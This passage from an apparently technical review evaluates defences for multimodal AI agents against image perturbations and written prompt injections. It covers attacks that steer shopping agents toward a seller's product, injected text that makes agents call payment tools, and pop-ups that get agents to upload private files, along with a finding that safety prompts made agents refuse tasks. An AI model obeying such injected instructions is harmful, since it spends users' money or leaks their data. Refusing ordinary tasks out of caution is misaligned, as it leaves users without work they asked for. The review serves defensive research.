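In another respect, the attack is stronger than most real sellers could manage, because it uses the exact page, including the neighbouring products. A PRAC perturbation, by contrast, has to work on pages the attacker has never seen. The figures could therefore understate how well a purifier resists an ordinary seller, even if they overstate how well it resists the best attack on a known page.

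Lin and colleagues used the longer attack mentioned earlier as a convergence check, to see whether their attack was too weak. It ran for 180 rounds on 20 pages, with a fresh attempt of 100 rounds. The 15-point drop was for purification at a fixed level of 0.2, so 60 rounds were not enough against that defence. The four-step purifier's accuracy fell only from 97.5% to 95.0%.

The small drop in the four-step purifier's accuracy is weak evidence that 57.5% is close to the true figure. Its accuracy on these 20 pages started at 97.5%, far above the 57.5% on all 60, so either the pages were unusually hard to attack or the check used only part of the full attack.

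Another check looks for *gradient masking*, where a defence makes the gradient useless to an attacker without making the model more robust. According to Athalye and colleagues, one warning sign is that attacks don't succeed more often when larger perturbations are allowed, or don't always succeed when perturbation size is unlimited, as they should. Other signs are that an attack without access to the model beats one with access, or that random sampling finds successful perturbations that gradient-based attacks miss.

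On 10 pages, the four-step purifier's accuracy was 70% at budgets of 8/255 and 16/255, 75% at 24/255 and 30% at 128/255. For the fixed level, accuracy at the same budgets was 80%, 80%, 75% and 35%. The large drop at 128/255 shows that the gradient was useful. But the attack made almost no progress between 8/255 and 24/255, and each page counts for 10 points, so the check can't rule out partial masking.

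Lucky random noise is less likely to have skewed the results. When the team rescored the main purifier results with 32 new random versions, none changed by more than 2.6 points.

### Preparing for a range of JPEG qualities

An attacker who doesn't know the exact JPEG quality can harden a perturbation against a range of qualities. Lin and colleagues tested this on 126 photographs containing text, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Their original set of perturbations included one hardened against qualities from 60 to 95, and they then added one hardened against qualities from 10 to 95. The table gives robust accuracy against the most damaging perturbation in each set. Robust accuracy without a defence was 22.8%.

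| JPEG quality used by the agent | Original set | With the wider-range perturbation added | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 47.9% | 47.1% | 0.8 |
| 30 | 60.1% | 51.9% | 8.2 |
| 20 | 66.9% | 57.1% | 9.8 |

Adding a perturbation to a worst-case set can never raise the score. But the drop was much larger at qualities 20 and 30, which the attacker had not originally prepared for, than at 50, which was just outside the original attack's range. Part of the apparent strength of heavy compression therefore came from the attacker not having prepared for it.

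Heavy compression still helped after the attacker widened the range. In a test using a smooth approximation of JPEG at quality 10, robust accuracy fell only from 77.5% to 73.0%. Compression that severe probably destroys information that an attacker can't protect even with preparation, though the perturbations in this test were small.

The result matters for the shop pages, where JPEG at quality 10 had the highest robust accuracy of any simple filter (68.3%). The perturbations in that test were designed to withstand only qualities from 60 to 95, and the adaptive attack targeted only quality 60. Nobody has shown that accuracy would stay at 68.3% if a seller designed perturbations for quality 10.

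### When a perturbation works on another model

An attacker also has to know, or guess, the agent's model. Perturbations computed on one model usually work well on closely related models too. Seip and Hein computed theirs on Qwen3-VL, which chose the seller's product 94.4% of the time under one common type of agent instructions. Two fine-tuned versions, PEARL and SEA-LION-VL, chose it 93.3% and 94.0% of the time. A third, Cosmos-Reason2, chose it 57.8% of the time, so heavier retraining may make the attack less effective.

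Perturbations for web agents also transfer best between closely related models. Han and colleagues measured success rates of 81.2% to 93.5% on closely related models, but only 4.5% to 23.8% on models with a different architecture. On the latter, the perturbation still made the attacker's command more likely, but seldom likely enough for the agent to carry it out. In *MissClick*, targeted attacks transferred between OS-Atlas and UGround only 3.4% of the time in one direction and 8.7% in the other.

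Seip and Hein also computed a single image on three open models together. With this image, Qwen3-VL chose the product 88.4% of the time and Kimi-VL 73.8%. But the image had little effect on two small proprietary models. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite chose the product 25.0% of the time, up from 21.0% without an attack, and GPT-5.4-nano 17.9%, down from 20.9%.

Proprietary models may still be vulnerable to other perturbations. PRAC manipulates attention inside particular models, and attention may work differently in others. Other attacks make one picture resemble another to several public image encoders at once, in the hope that a closed model will make the same mistake. According to *Beyond Random Starts* (2026), the success of such attacks levels off only after about 300 rounds and can still improve after 1,000. The attack described earlier that succeeded 66.7% of the time on five closed models didn't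 involve agents, but making a poor product look like the one the user wants might mislead a shopping agent.

### What secrecy is worth

Keeping the filter secret helps only if attackers can't discover it or prepare for all the likely choices. Trail of Bits identified the resizing methods of commercial products without internal access. Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) later recovered the patch size and resizing behaviour of models including GPT and Claude in *Steal the Patch Size*, just by sending images and reading the answers.

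Researchers asked each model to count the squares in a coloured grid, gradually changing the squares' size. When the edges of the squares line up with the boundaries between the model's patches, each patch contains only one colour and the model tends to miscount. With patches 28 pixels wide, accuracy would drop when the squares are 28, 56, 84 pixels wide, and so on.

If the server shrinks every image to a fixed size, the attacker places the grid in a larger blank frame. The distance between drops is then

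patch size × frame width / width after resizing

For example, if the server shrinks a 2,000-pixel frame to 1,000 pixels, the drops for 28-pixel patches occur every 56 pixels. This spacing gives the attacker only the ratio between the patch size and the final width. To find the final width, the attacker resizes test images to each likely width in advance and checks which width changes the model's answers least. Hu and colleagues report that knowing the preprocessing made attacks computed on other models more effective, because the attacker could avoid distortion from resizing and padding.

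A developer's own filter is harder to identify if outsiders can't use the agent. If anyone can sign up for the agent, an attacker can test images until one works. Even without access, an attacker can prepare for a wide range of possible preprocessing, as the JPEG results show.

Nasr and colleagues give a rough measure of how much secrecy helps a defence against written attacks. The defence, MELON, runs an agent a second time with a hidden dummy request and checks whether it takes the same actions. Attacks succeeded 95% of the time when attackers had full knowledge of the defence, and still succeeded 76% of the time when they had none.

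Results from unprepared attackers still reflect a real threat. A seller usually uploads the same photo for every visitor and may not know which agents will see it. Someone who reuses a published attack unchanged fits the description of an unprepared attacker even more closely. A grey-box test may be fairly realistic for an agent with an unusual filter and a proprietary model, but it's a poor guide for an agent that combines a popular open model with JPEG at quality 75, because an attacker would try that combination early.

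### What randomness is worth

Random settings prevent an attacker from preparing for one exact version of the image, but the attacker can still learn or guess the range of settings and build an attack that works on average across that range. Athalye and colleagues consider it reasonable to keep the individual random choices secret, but testers should assume that the attacker knows how the software makes them.

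Random preprocessing is more useful when the versions it produces of an image differ so much that no small perturbation works on most of them. Noise 16 and the four-step purifier are both random, but the purifier adds far more noise. Under the adaptive attack, robust accuracy was 12.1% with Noise 16 and 57.5% with the purifier. Varying JPEG quality between 70 and 90 would probably add little protection, since attackers already prepare for that range.

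An agent that draws a new random version at every attempt can also give an attacker more chances. If a perturbation works on 10% of versions and the agent tries a page five times with independent draws, the attack has a 41% chance of succeeding at least once. The software should therefore limit retries or use voting.

### What a defence paper should report

The asymmetry noted by Athalye and colleagues sets the standard for a convincing test. One working attack is enough to break a defence, but no number of failed attacks proves it secure. Together with the recommendations of Lin and colleagues and Nasr and colleagues, this suggests a minimum for any paper that proposes preprocessing for agents:

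- **The attacker.** The paper should state the perturbation budget, the altered area, and what the attacker knows about the model, the filter and its random settings. It should also say whether the attacker can send test images to the agent.
- **Accuracy with and without attacks.** Clean cost, robust accuracy and attack success rate should all come from the same model and filter settings, with the number of pages and a margin of error.
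- **An adaptive attack.** The attacker should target the final version of the defence, using BPDA or EOT where needed. If the developers change the defence afterwards, they have to repeat the test.
- **Evidence that the attack was strong enough.** This includes more rounds, fresh starts and larger budgets. The score for each page should be the result of the most damaging attack on that page.
- **Fair comparisons.** The undefended agent should face an equally strong attack, and so should the best simple filter at matched clean cost.
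- **Everything needed to repeat the attack.** This means the code and every setting, including the readout. Nasr and colleagues also recommend that developers try to break their own defence by hand.

Lin and colleagues come closest to this standard, although they lack an equally strong attack on the undefended agent. Seip and Hein attacked through JPEG but didn't measure how it affects performance on clean inputs. Han and colleagues measured clean accuracy with JPEG, blur and noise, but their attacker didn't prepare for those filters. Most of the attacks still got through JPEG, so an adaptive test was hardly necessary to show that it was inadequate, but such a test is essential when a filter appears to work.

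## Written instructions that survive image processing

Unlike a perturbation, an instruction written in ordinary letters gets through an agent's filters as long as it stays readable, and developers choose filter settings that keep letters readable.

### Readable for the user, readable for the attacker

Resizing, compression and blur apply the same calculation to every part of an image, whatever the text says. If the agent can still read the smallest and faintest text it needs, it can also read an attacker's instructions written at the same size and contrast.

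A filter can remove the attacker's text and keep the user's only if the attacker's is smaller or fainter than anything the user needs. Attackers sometimes have reason to use small or faint text, because people easily miss it. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) measured how text size and image quality affect written attacks. They drew 1,000 harmful requests as black text on white images and asked four models to follow the instructions. The table shows how often each model complied.

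| Text in the image | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6-pixel font | 0.3% | 1.2% | 15.0% | 23.9% |
| 8-pixel font | 3.5% | 10.5% | 67.9% | 40.8% |
| 10-pixel font | 6.4% | 21.6% | 73.5% | 43.1% |
| 20-pixel font | 6.0% | 18.0% | 74.5% | 43.4% |
| 20-pixel font, half the contrast | 7.6% | 14.9% | 75.4% | 41.7% |
| 20-pixel font, blur of 2 pixels | 5.5% | 14.9% | 73.5% | 38.3% |
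| 20-pixel font, blur of 5 pixels | 2.7% | 0.7% | 26.7% | 25.2% |

Two runs with a 20-pixel font differed by up to 5 points, so small differences in the table mean little. The scores also depend on how willing each model is to answer harmful requests, which is why GPT-4o scores low even on large text. Most of the change in scores still comes between font sizes of 6 and 10 pixels. Capital letters in a 6-pixel font are only about 4 pixels tall, which fits the earlier finding that most models read clean text well down to about 5 pixels.

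A 2-pixel blur would make small print very hard to read, but it hardly affected instructions in a 20-pixel font. Even with a 5-pixel blur, which is far too strong for any ordinary page, Mistral Large 3 complied with more than a quarter of the requests.

Faint text follows a similar pattern. In *Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026), attack success fell from 64% to 18% as the attacker's text became closer in colour to its background. According to Chen, Tsai and colleagues, whose own attack is described below, that test had no competing user task, so the rates would probably be lower for a working agent.

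A developer could use a filter to set a minimum size and contrast for text, but honest pages have small print too. If the software halves an image, letters 8 pixels tall shrink to 4 pixels, whether they belong to an attacker's hidden sentence or a footnote saying that a subscription renews automatically. The attacker can respond by using larger text, but the company that wrote the footnote doesn't know about the filter. A minimum size mainly forces attackers to write text that a person could notice, so it helps only if someone looks at the image.

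### An attack on questions about documents

In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) tested filters against written instructions on 100 scanned documents. A user asked the model a question about each document, and the model had access to a tool, such as one for paying bills, that it was supposed to use only if the user's request required it. The attack adds a line of readable text to the document, and another AI model rewords that line until the target model makes the attacker's tool call. The attack counted as successful only if the target model called the tool the attacker intended, with exactly the intended arguments.

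This kind of attack worked much better on closed models than computed perturbations did. Two perturbation methods, one of them the VisualWebArena attack, never produced the required tool call, even with no limit on how much they could change the pixels. A third succeeded at most 10% of the time. The reworded line succeeded between 47% and 85% of the time on the three commercial models, compared with between 0% and 18% for ordinary written instructions in the style of an earlier benchmark.

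Chen and colleagues then applied several defences to the finished attack images:

| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Low-quality JPEG | 21% | 24% | 65% |
| Halving the resolution and restoring it | 4% | 25% | 57% |
| Prompt: treat text in images as data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| Prompt: use tools only if the user's message requires it | 46% | 8% | 18% |
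| Extracted text, with suspected instructions removed | 38% | 19% | 46% |
| The same, with a warning about the image | 32% | 3% | 16% |
| Extracted text, unfiltered but marked as untrusted | 21% | 6% | 5% |

JPEG compression roughly halved the attack's success rate on two models, but the attack still worked more than one time in five. Halving the resolution almost stopped it on GPT-5.5, but it still worked more than half the time on Gemini 3.1 Pro. With 100 documents, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points.

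The defences are probably weaker than these figures suggest. The attacker had up to 1,600 attempts per document against the undefended model and none against the defended one. An attacker who expected the resolution to be halved could use larger text from the start. Some of the drop may also be due to chance, because the search stops at the first wording that works, and some of those wordings would probably fail on a second run even without a defence.

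The study reports neither clean nor robust accuracy for any of the defences, so it is unknown how many of the 100 questions GPT-5.5 could still answer after the resolution was halved. A developer would need that figure before adopting this defence, which had the most impressive result in the table.

### Why blurring helped one model more than another

Chen and colleagues also varied the attacker's text, with no defence in place. By default, they made the line as large as would fit across the page. To lower the contrast, they faded the dark band behind the text towards the colour of the page.

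| Attacker's text | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default size and contrast | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| 16-pixel font | 43% | 24% | 82% |
| 12-pixel font | 34% | 12% | 71% |
| 8-pixel font | 5% | 7% | 76% |
| Medium contrast | 30% | 26% | 82% |
| Low contrast | 13% | 0% | 82% |
| Lowest contrast | 0% | 0% | 77% |

Halving the resolution may have helped GPT-5.5 so much because it has a similar effect to shrinking the text, although the study didn't test this explanation. After an image is halved and enlarged again, a 16-pixel letter has about as much detail as an 8-pixel one. Reducing the font from 16 to 8 pixels cut the attack's success on GPT-5.5 from 43% to 5%, and halving the resolution cut it by a similar amount, from 47% to 4%.

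The explanation works less well for the other two models, on which blurring text and shrinking it evidently have different effects. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the smaller font made little difference, but halving the resolution cut success by 28 points. On Claude Opus 4.7, the smaller font reduced success by about 70% and halving the resolution by about 47%.

It is also unclear whether the models stopped reading the text or only stopped obeying it. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, tested reading and obeying separately by hiding commands in page images. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite copied out 91% of the commands that asked for an extra line in the answer, but carried out only 38%. GPT-5-nano copied out 52% and carried out none. When the user allowed the model to follow the page's instructions, Gemini carried out all of them on the same images.

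Blurring can make a model less likely to obey small text that it can still read, or it can make the text illegible. If the text is illegible, the model loses legitimate footnotes as well as the attack. A developer can check for this by asking the agent to transcribe small print from blurred pages that contain no attack.

### Extracting the text and labelling it

Models can read an instruction without obeying it, so a developer can try to make the difference between reading and obeying clearer to the model. One way is to extract the text by character recognition and tell the model that it came from an untrusted source. In the most consistent defence tested by Chen and colleagues, a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, copied out all the text in the document. The main model then received the user's question, the original image and the copied text, with a note before and after the text marking it as untrusted.

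Surprisingly, this did better than having GPT-5-mini remove suspected instructions. One possible reason is that the main model still received the image, so removing the attacker's line from the copy left the line in the image with nothing marking it as untrusted. The unfiltered version included the line and labelled it untrusted.

Leaving out the image would close that gap and keep perturbations away from the main model, although an attacker could then target the character recognition software. The agent would also lose photographs, icons and much of the page layout. It could click on a button only if the recognition software also reported where each piece of text was.

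Extracting the text from page images can even make a model more likely to follow commands written in them. Liu and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B the same 89 documents in three forms and measured how often it carried out commands to add a line or change the format of its answer. It did so 71.0% of the time with the original text, 41.8% with text extracted from the page images, and 1.1% with the images themselves. In every case, the system prompt told the model to treat the document as untrusted. Labelling a document as untrusted therefore can't be relied on to offset the extra influence that text seems to have, at least for a small open model.

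A more selective approach blurs only the text that looks dangerous. *Devil in the Lens* (2026), a study of AI models on wearable devices, proposes a filter called TaCo-Guard. It finds each piece of text by character recognition, uses a language model to score its risk from 0 to 1, and blurs the high-risk pieces before the main model receives the image. This avoids the basic limit because the filter considers what the words mean. Its protection depends on the scoring, which is difficult because honest documents contain instructions too. For example, the wording alone isn't enough to tell whether an invoice with instructions to pay a new account number is genuine or fraudulent.

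### Drawing untrusted text as an image

*Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, September 2026) introduced a defence called Pictionary that does the opposite, turning text into pictures. It is designed for agents that receive emails, web pages and files as text. The agent's software draws all such material as black letters on a white image before the model receives it. The system prompt, the user's request and the tool descriptions remain text. The software usually can't tell which material an attacker controls, so it draws the output of every tool.

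The idea relies on models having learned to follow instructions mainly from text. In training, images usually serve as material to describe or answer questions about. In one experiment, six models received two conflicting instructions, one as text and one in an image. They followed the text instruction between 2 and 300 times as often as the one in the image, although they followed either one almost every time when it came alone.

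The main tests used AgentDojo, a simulated environment in which agents handle banking, office work, travel and Slack messages. The team first tried seven fixed attack templates. They then collected stronger attacks from two automated methods and seven human experts, who spent 144 hours on the task at a cost of about $20,000. Some of these attacks targeted the images directly. In the last test, a case counted as a success for the attacker if any of the collected attacks worked.

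| Model | Fixed attacks, text → image | Strongest attacks, text → image | Clean cost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% → 0.0% | 14.3% → 11.9% | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.5% → 0.8% | 97.6% → 9.5% | −6.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% → 0.0% | 19.0% → 16.7% | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 29.2% → 7.7% | 83.3% → 31.0% | −3.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 50.8% → 12.3% | 77.8% → 40.0% | −0.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 90.0% → 49.2% | 100.0% → 97.8% | 9.2 |

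A negative clean cost means that the agent did better with images. This may be chance, because the clean test repeats only 20 different user tasks. The strongest attacks covered at most 45 banking cases per model, so the drops for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 are each about one case. The defence made a large difference for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini and almost none for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

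Drawing text as an image lowers performance most on tasks where every character matters. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, GPT-5.4 mini solved 56% of 100 problems with images and 66% with text. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 57% with images and 66% with text, while Kimi K2.6 solved 65% with either. To edit a file, the agent has to reproduce the existing code exactly. With images, 37.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's edits failed because the code it tried to replace wasn't in the file, compared with 0.8% with text. On customer-service conversations, the three models lost only 0.9 to 2.1 points.

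Similar errors would matter on an invoice. In a test where models copied out AgentDojo pages from images, Claude Haiku 4.5 got 99.4% of all words right but only 92.7% of those containing a digit, an @ sign or a web address. Many of the errors were in long numbers, where models miscounted zeros or swapped digits. At that rate, if errors were independent, the model would copy all five such items on an invoice correctly only 68% of the time.

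Rendering every tool result as images raised the cost of a task by 26% to 55%. Long results also have to be split into pages. In a test with long office documents, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 90% of tasks when results were supplied as text, 14% when they were supplied as one very tall image, and 99% when they were supplied as separate page images. Anthropic's server rejected many of the tall images for exceeding its size limit.

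Liu and colleagues show that the protection from turning text into images depends on how the software draws the page. They tested six models on 191 documents containing commands to add a line, change the answer's format or replace the answer. The first two kinds of attack succeeded less often with images on every model, but Qwen3-VL-8B still replaced its answer 78.0% of the time, compared with 98.7% with text. Enlarging the font from 20 to 32 pixels and widening the image from 704 to 1,280 pixels each raised the success rate of such an attack on that model by more than 25 points. The coarsest setting gave more protection but lowered the model's score on ordinary questions from 48.7 to 42.2, so a developer who chooses the font still has to trade protection against performance on the user's task.

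Much of the benefit also disappeared when the attacker could try eight wordings instead of one. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the gap between text and images for attacks that add a line shrank from 37.4 points to 3.3. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite behaved similarly, but GPT-5-nano remained much safer with images. Qwen3-VL-8B also had more trouble combining facts from images. On questions that required two separate passages, its score with images was 62% of its score with text.

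Zhang, Baroian and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not protect screenshots, scanned invoices or product photos, because any words an attacker puts in them are already part of an image. It can still protect the text that an agent receives through other channels, including web-page code and emails.

An attacker who controls both text and images can do better than with text alone. Chen and colleagues simulated OpenClaw, a personal assistant agent, reading messages from strangers in a chat channel. Text attacks never succeeded against GPT-5.5 and succeeded 32% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Adding an image raised these rates to 90% and 100%, respectively. OpenClaw surrounds strangers' messages with warnings, which may have made the text attacks less effective without weakening the images as much.

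The gap between text and images may also narrow as models change. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues trained three open models to follow harmless instructions drawn as images, and the success rate of attacks through images rose by 13 to 19 points. They warn that training agents to operate screens could unintentionally have the same effect.

### Warning the model in its prompt

A warning in the system prompt needs no image processing, so it doesn't blur legitimate footnotes. *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tested such a warning on 306 web pages imitating Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, a messaging service and an email service. Pop-ups, messages or emails on these pages told the agent to do something harmful, such as uploading a private file.

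Without the extra warning, agents that controlled a whole computer completed the attacker's task between 0% and 51% of the time, depending on the model and site. Agents confined to a browser did so between 17% and 100% of the time. The warning had no significant overall effect, as it reduced attack success for some combinations of model and site and raised it for others.

The user's request made a much bigger difference in one comparison. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attacker's task 96.7% of the time when the user wanted replies to emails, but 16.7% when the user wanted a summary. Cao and colleagues attribute this to how closely the attacker's request resembled the user's, since sending a file fits naturally into answering an email.

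The models in that study are now old, but Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested the same warning on a newer one, Qwen3-VL-8B, in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* and got similar results. On 52 VPI-Bench pages with a download button, an agent working only from screenshots clicked the button 82.7% of the time without the warning and 67.3% with it. A browser agent completed the attacker's task in 35.1% of runs, with or without the warning.

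The warning did even less against pop-ups that looked ordinary, such as a request to sign in again. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues found that the screenshot agent completed the attacker's task 96.5% of the time with the warning and 92.0% without it. After the attacker adapted the wording to the warning, the rate was 99.1%. These pop-ups contain no obviously harmful instructions, so a warning about malicious instructions does little to help the agent recognise them.

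Warnings seem to work better on larger commercial models. In tests by Chen and colleagues, telling the model to treat text in images as data cut attack success from 47% to 11% on Claude Opus 4.7 and from 85% to 14% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only from 47% to 36% on GPT-5.5. The attackers hadn't prepared for either prompt, and the prompt about tool use gave the attack's usual opening words as an example of what to ignore, which an attacker could easily change. OpenClaw's own prompt also forbids following instructions in outside material, but the attackers prepared for that prompt and achieved success rates of 90% and 100%.

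## Where preprocessing fits among an agent's other safeguards

Image filters let readable instructions through, and warnings in the prompt often fail against requests that look ordinary. An agent that can spend money or delete files therefore needs safeguards that still work after an attack has misled the model. The value of preprocessing depends on how many attacks the other safeguards already stop.

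### Seven layers, from file to click

The table lists the safeguards in the order in which an image, and then the agent's command, passes through them.

| Layer | What it addresses | What passes through |
|---|---|---|
| File normalisation: one upright frame, blended transparency, no metadata, limited size | Pictures or text that only the model would receive | Perturbations and readable instructions |
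| Image cleaning: compression, noise, purification | Perturbations, mainly from attackers who haven't prepared for it | Readable instructions and some hardened perturbations |
| Detection | Suspicious text and unusual images | Attacks that look like ordinary content |
| A robust model | Attacks similar to those used in its training | Unfamiliar attacks |
| A check on the proposed action | Actions that break a stated rule, such as a price limit | Harmful actions that break no rule |
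| Limited permissions | The damage from any successful attack | Misuse of the access that the task requires |
| User confirmation | Costly or irreversible actions | Anything the user approves without noticing the problem |

Suppose a fraudster sends an invoice in a supplier's name but with a different bank account. The image is sharp, the file is normal, the pixels contain no perturbation, and the text reads like that of any other invoice. Checking the account number against the supplier's stored record would stop the payment, and so would allowing the agent to pay only known accounts.

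File normalisation comes first. Detection comes after resizing, so that the detector checks the image the model will receive. Cleaning changes the image statistics that some detectors rely on, so the developer has to set the detector's threshold using cleaned images.

A developer can find where an attack gets through by measuring each component separately. The framework by Wu and colleagues treats an agent as a graph of components and analyses its robustness along the connections between them.

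### Checking the price before buying

Qian and Kang (2026), in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, tested filters, robust encoders and an action check against the same attack. They built 200 simulated shopping screens, each with a cheap item and an expensive one, and told the agent to keep to a clear price limit. The attacker left the displayed price unchanged but altered the expensive item's photo by at most 8/255, so that the model's internal summary of it resembled those of cheap household goods. In 45% of the successful attacks they inspected, the agent acknowledged the high price but still treated the item as good value.

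A *robust encoder* is an image encoder retrained so that perturbations change its output less. Robust-CLIP does this by training on perturbed images, and AdPO does it by teaching the model to prefer correct answers. *Verify-then-Act* blocks an action until a separate, rule-based module has confirmed the critical condition, such as the price.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
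| None | 82% | 96% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 72% | 94% |
| Gaussian blur of 1.0 | 68% | 92% |
| Robust-CLIP | 58% | 93% |
| AdPO | 53% | 95% |
| Verify-then-Act | 12% | 88% |
| Verify-then-Act with Robust-CLIP | 9% | 87% |

The check worked much better than any change to the image or the encoder, probably because the attack left the price text intact, so a separate program could still read it. The check also lowered clean accuracy by 8 points, more than any other single defence. AdPO lowered it by only 1 point and removed about a third of the successful attacks, but it requires retraining the encoder, which a developer who rents a closed model can't do.

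A rule can check that a coffee machine costs less than $50, but not that a T-shirt is the best of five, the kind of choice that Seip and Hein's attack manipulated. Qian and Kang also point out that an attacker could target the program that reads the price. They don't report how often the agent bought the right item under attack, so some of the blocked purchases may have left the user with nothing. The agent ran on Qwen-VL-Chat, a model from 2023.

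In a preliminary test, giving the agent the page's code instead of a screenshot reduced the attack success rate from 82% to 13%. When the agent received both, the rate was 52%. However, page code can also contain hidden instructions.

### Training the agent against attacks

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Modality Multi-Stage Adversarial Safety Training*, trained the agent itself to resist attacks. Their attacker adds elements to the page's code, such as a false error message with a form, to get the agent to enter private data. The form appears in the screenshot and in the text list of page elements that the agent receives. Like other readable text, the form survives image preprocessing.

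The training has three stages. A small model, Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, is first trained to imitate successful runs by a larger model. It then learns from attacked pages paired with the correct action and with reasoning that never mentions the attack. Finally, it plays both the attacker and the agent. The agent loses points for failing the task even if it leaks nothing, so it can't score well by refusing to act.

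The table gives the results on about 100 tasks in VisualWebArena.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2% | 6.2% |
| Safety prompt | 8.2% | 3.1% |
| Training | 21.4% | 10.2% |
| Both | 7.2% | 8.2% |

The safety prompt stopped more attacks than training did, but the agent completed half as many tasks. Liu, Li and colleagues attribute the lower completion rate to the agent refusing to act. However, the difference is about three tasks and could be due to chance. The prompt didn't reduce completion on a set of simpler tasks. The agent also completed at most one task in ten, so it is too weak to show how the training would affect a useful agent.

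### How much two layers stop together

The share of attacks that pass two layers is

share passing both = share passing the first × share of those that also pass the second

Suppose image cleaning lets through 25% of attacks and an action check lets through 10%. Together they let through 2.5% only if their failures are independent, that is, if attacks that get past the cleaning are just as likely as others to get past the check. If every attack that passes the check also passes the cleaning, 10% get through, the same as with the check alone.

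The studies above can be used to test whether the defences fail independently. In the shopping study, Robust-CLIP alone reduced the attack success rate from 82% to 58%, and Verify-then-Act alone reduced it to 12%. If their failures were independent, the combined rate would be 58% × 12/82, or 8.5%. The measured rate was 9%, a difference of one screen in 200. In the training study, the same calculation gives 4.3%, but the measured rate was 7.2%. This suggests that the defences miss some of the same attacks more often than chance would predict, although the margin of error is about 5 points.

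The same attack is likely to get past two safeguards when both depend on the same information. For example, an attacker who designs a perturbation to survive JPEG compression will probably choose smooth changes that also survive blurring. An image filter and a rule that checks the price of a purchase are less likely to fail together.

A filter helps less when an agent already has a stronger defence. On its own, JPEG compression cut attack success from 82% to 72% and lowered clean accuracy by 2 points. If it were added to Verify-then-Act and the two defences failed independently, it would cut attack success only from 12% to 10.5%. Assuming the same 2-point loss in clean accuracy, and that a hijacked task is no worse than a failed one, adding JPEG would do more good than harm only if attackers tampered with more than half of all pages. Without Verify-then-Act, the threshold would be one page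 in six. Both thresholds favour JPEG because they assume that every prevented hijack becomes a correct purchase.

### Detecting tampered screenshots

*SnapGuard* looks for two signs of an attack. One is an unusually smooth image. The software measures how sharply brightness changes at each pixel, then calculates the variance of those values:

variance = average of *g*² − (average of *g*)²

Here *g* is the size of the change in brightness at a pixel. Two ordinary images scored about 17,000, while two malicious ones scored 457 and 2,672. The detector flags anything below 4,450. Blurring a screenshot lowers its score, so doing this before detection could cause false alarms unless the developer adjusts the threshold.

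The other sign is text that asks for an action, such as entering a password, opening a link or abandoning the user's task. To find pale text, the software runs character recognition twice, once on the original and once with the nearly white areas inverted.

The detector caught 66% of 2,185 malicious images from eight attacks, and its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real, was 0.75. Detection rates varied widely between attacks. It caught about 82% of the VPI-Bench pages and 53% of the screenshots with perturbations across the whole page. It caught 75% of the VisualWebArena attacks in separate images but only 13% of those in screenshots, so it may help to check each product photo as well as the page.

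False alarms are a serious problem for an agent that checks every step. The detector raised them on 4% of clean separate images and 14% of clean screenshots. Over 20 independent screenshots, a 14% rate gives a 95% chance of at least one false alarm. The F1 score also depends on how common attacks are, and about 70% of the test images were malicious. If attackers tampered with one screenshot in 1,000, the detector would raise about 140 false alarms for each real attack, and it might still miss that attack.

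Each check took 1.81 seconds, or about 36 seconds over 20 steps. A detector based on GPT-4o raised no false alarms and caught 55% of attacks, but took 14.5 seconds per image. *WebAgentGuard* (2026) describes a guard model that runs in parallel with the agent, which may reduce the delay. According to *WARD* (2026), existing guard models also work poorly on unfamiliar sites and can be attacked themselves. WARD's training data therefore includes attacks aimed at the guard.

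### An attack without suspicious signs

A perturbation that makes an agent prefer one product adds no suspicious text, and the resulting click looks like any other. Han and colleagues tested the WebMirage attack against three defences built for other attacks. The attack's success rate was 91.9% without a defence, 86.5% with a detector of injected text, 90.5% with a check that compares image captions, and 91.9% with a check for risky actions.

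Another defence, designed for WebMirage, replaced the short label of each item on the page, such as "A", with a random six-character code at every step, so that a fixed perturbation couldn't steer the model towards a predictable answer. On 630 retail tasks and five models, it reduced attack success from 93.8% to 11.7%, but it also reduced accuracy without an attack from 100% to 15.9%.

Most of that protection may occur because the agent can't use the codes. If the codes spoiled 84.1% of decisions whether or not there was an attack, attack success would fall to 14.9%, close to the measured rate. Han and colleagues suggest training models to handle random codes, but it is unknown whether the defence would still work after that training.

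The later steps of a task rarely corrected the mistake. The attack caused the agent SeeAct to make the wrong selection in 90.0% of tasks, and the agent went on to complete the purchase or booking in 86.9%. Most of the remaining attacks failed because of page errors, pop-ups or login requests. A confirmation screen with the product's name, photo and price would give the user a chance to notice the mistake before paying.

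### Repeated attacks and what developers report

If an attack succeeds with probability *p* each time, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent encounters is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

An attack with an 8% success rate has a 98.5% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent encounters. To keep that chance below 1%, the success rate would have to be about 0.02%. If all 50 encounters involve the same photo and an agent that always responds in the same way, the chance stays at 8%.

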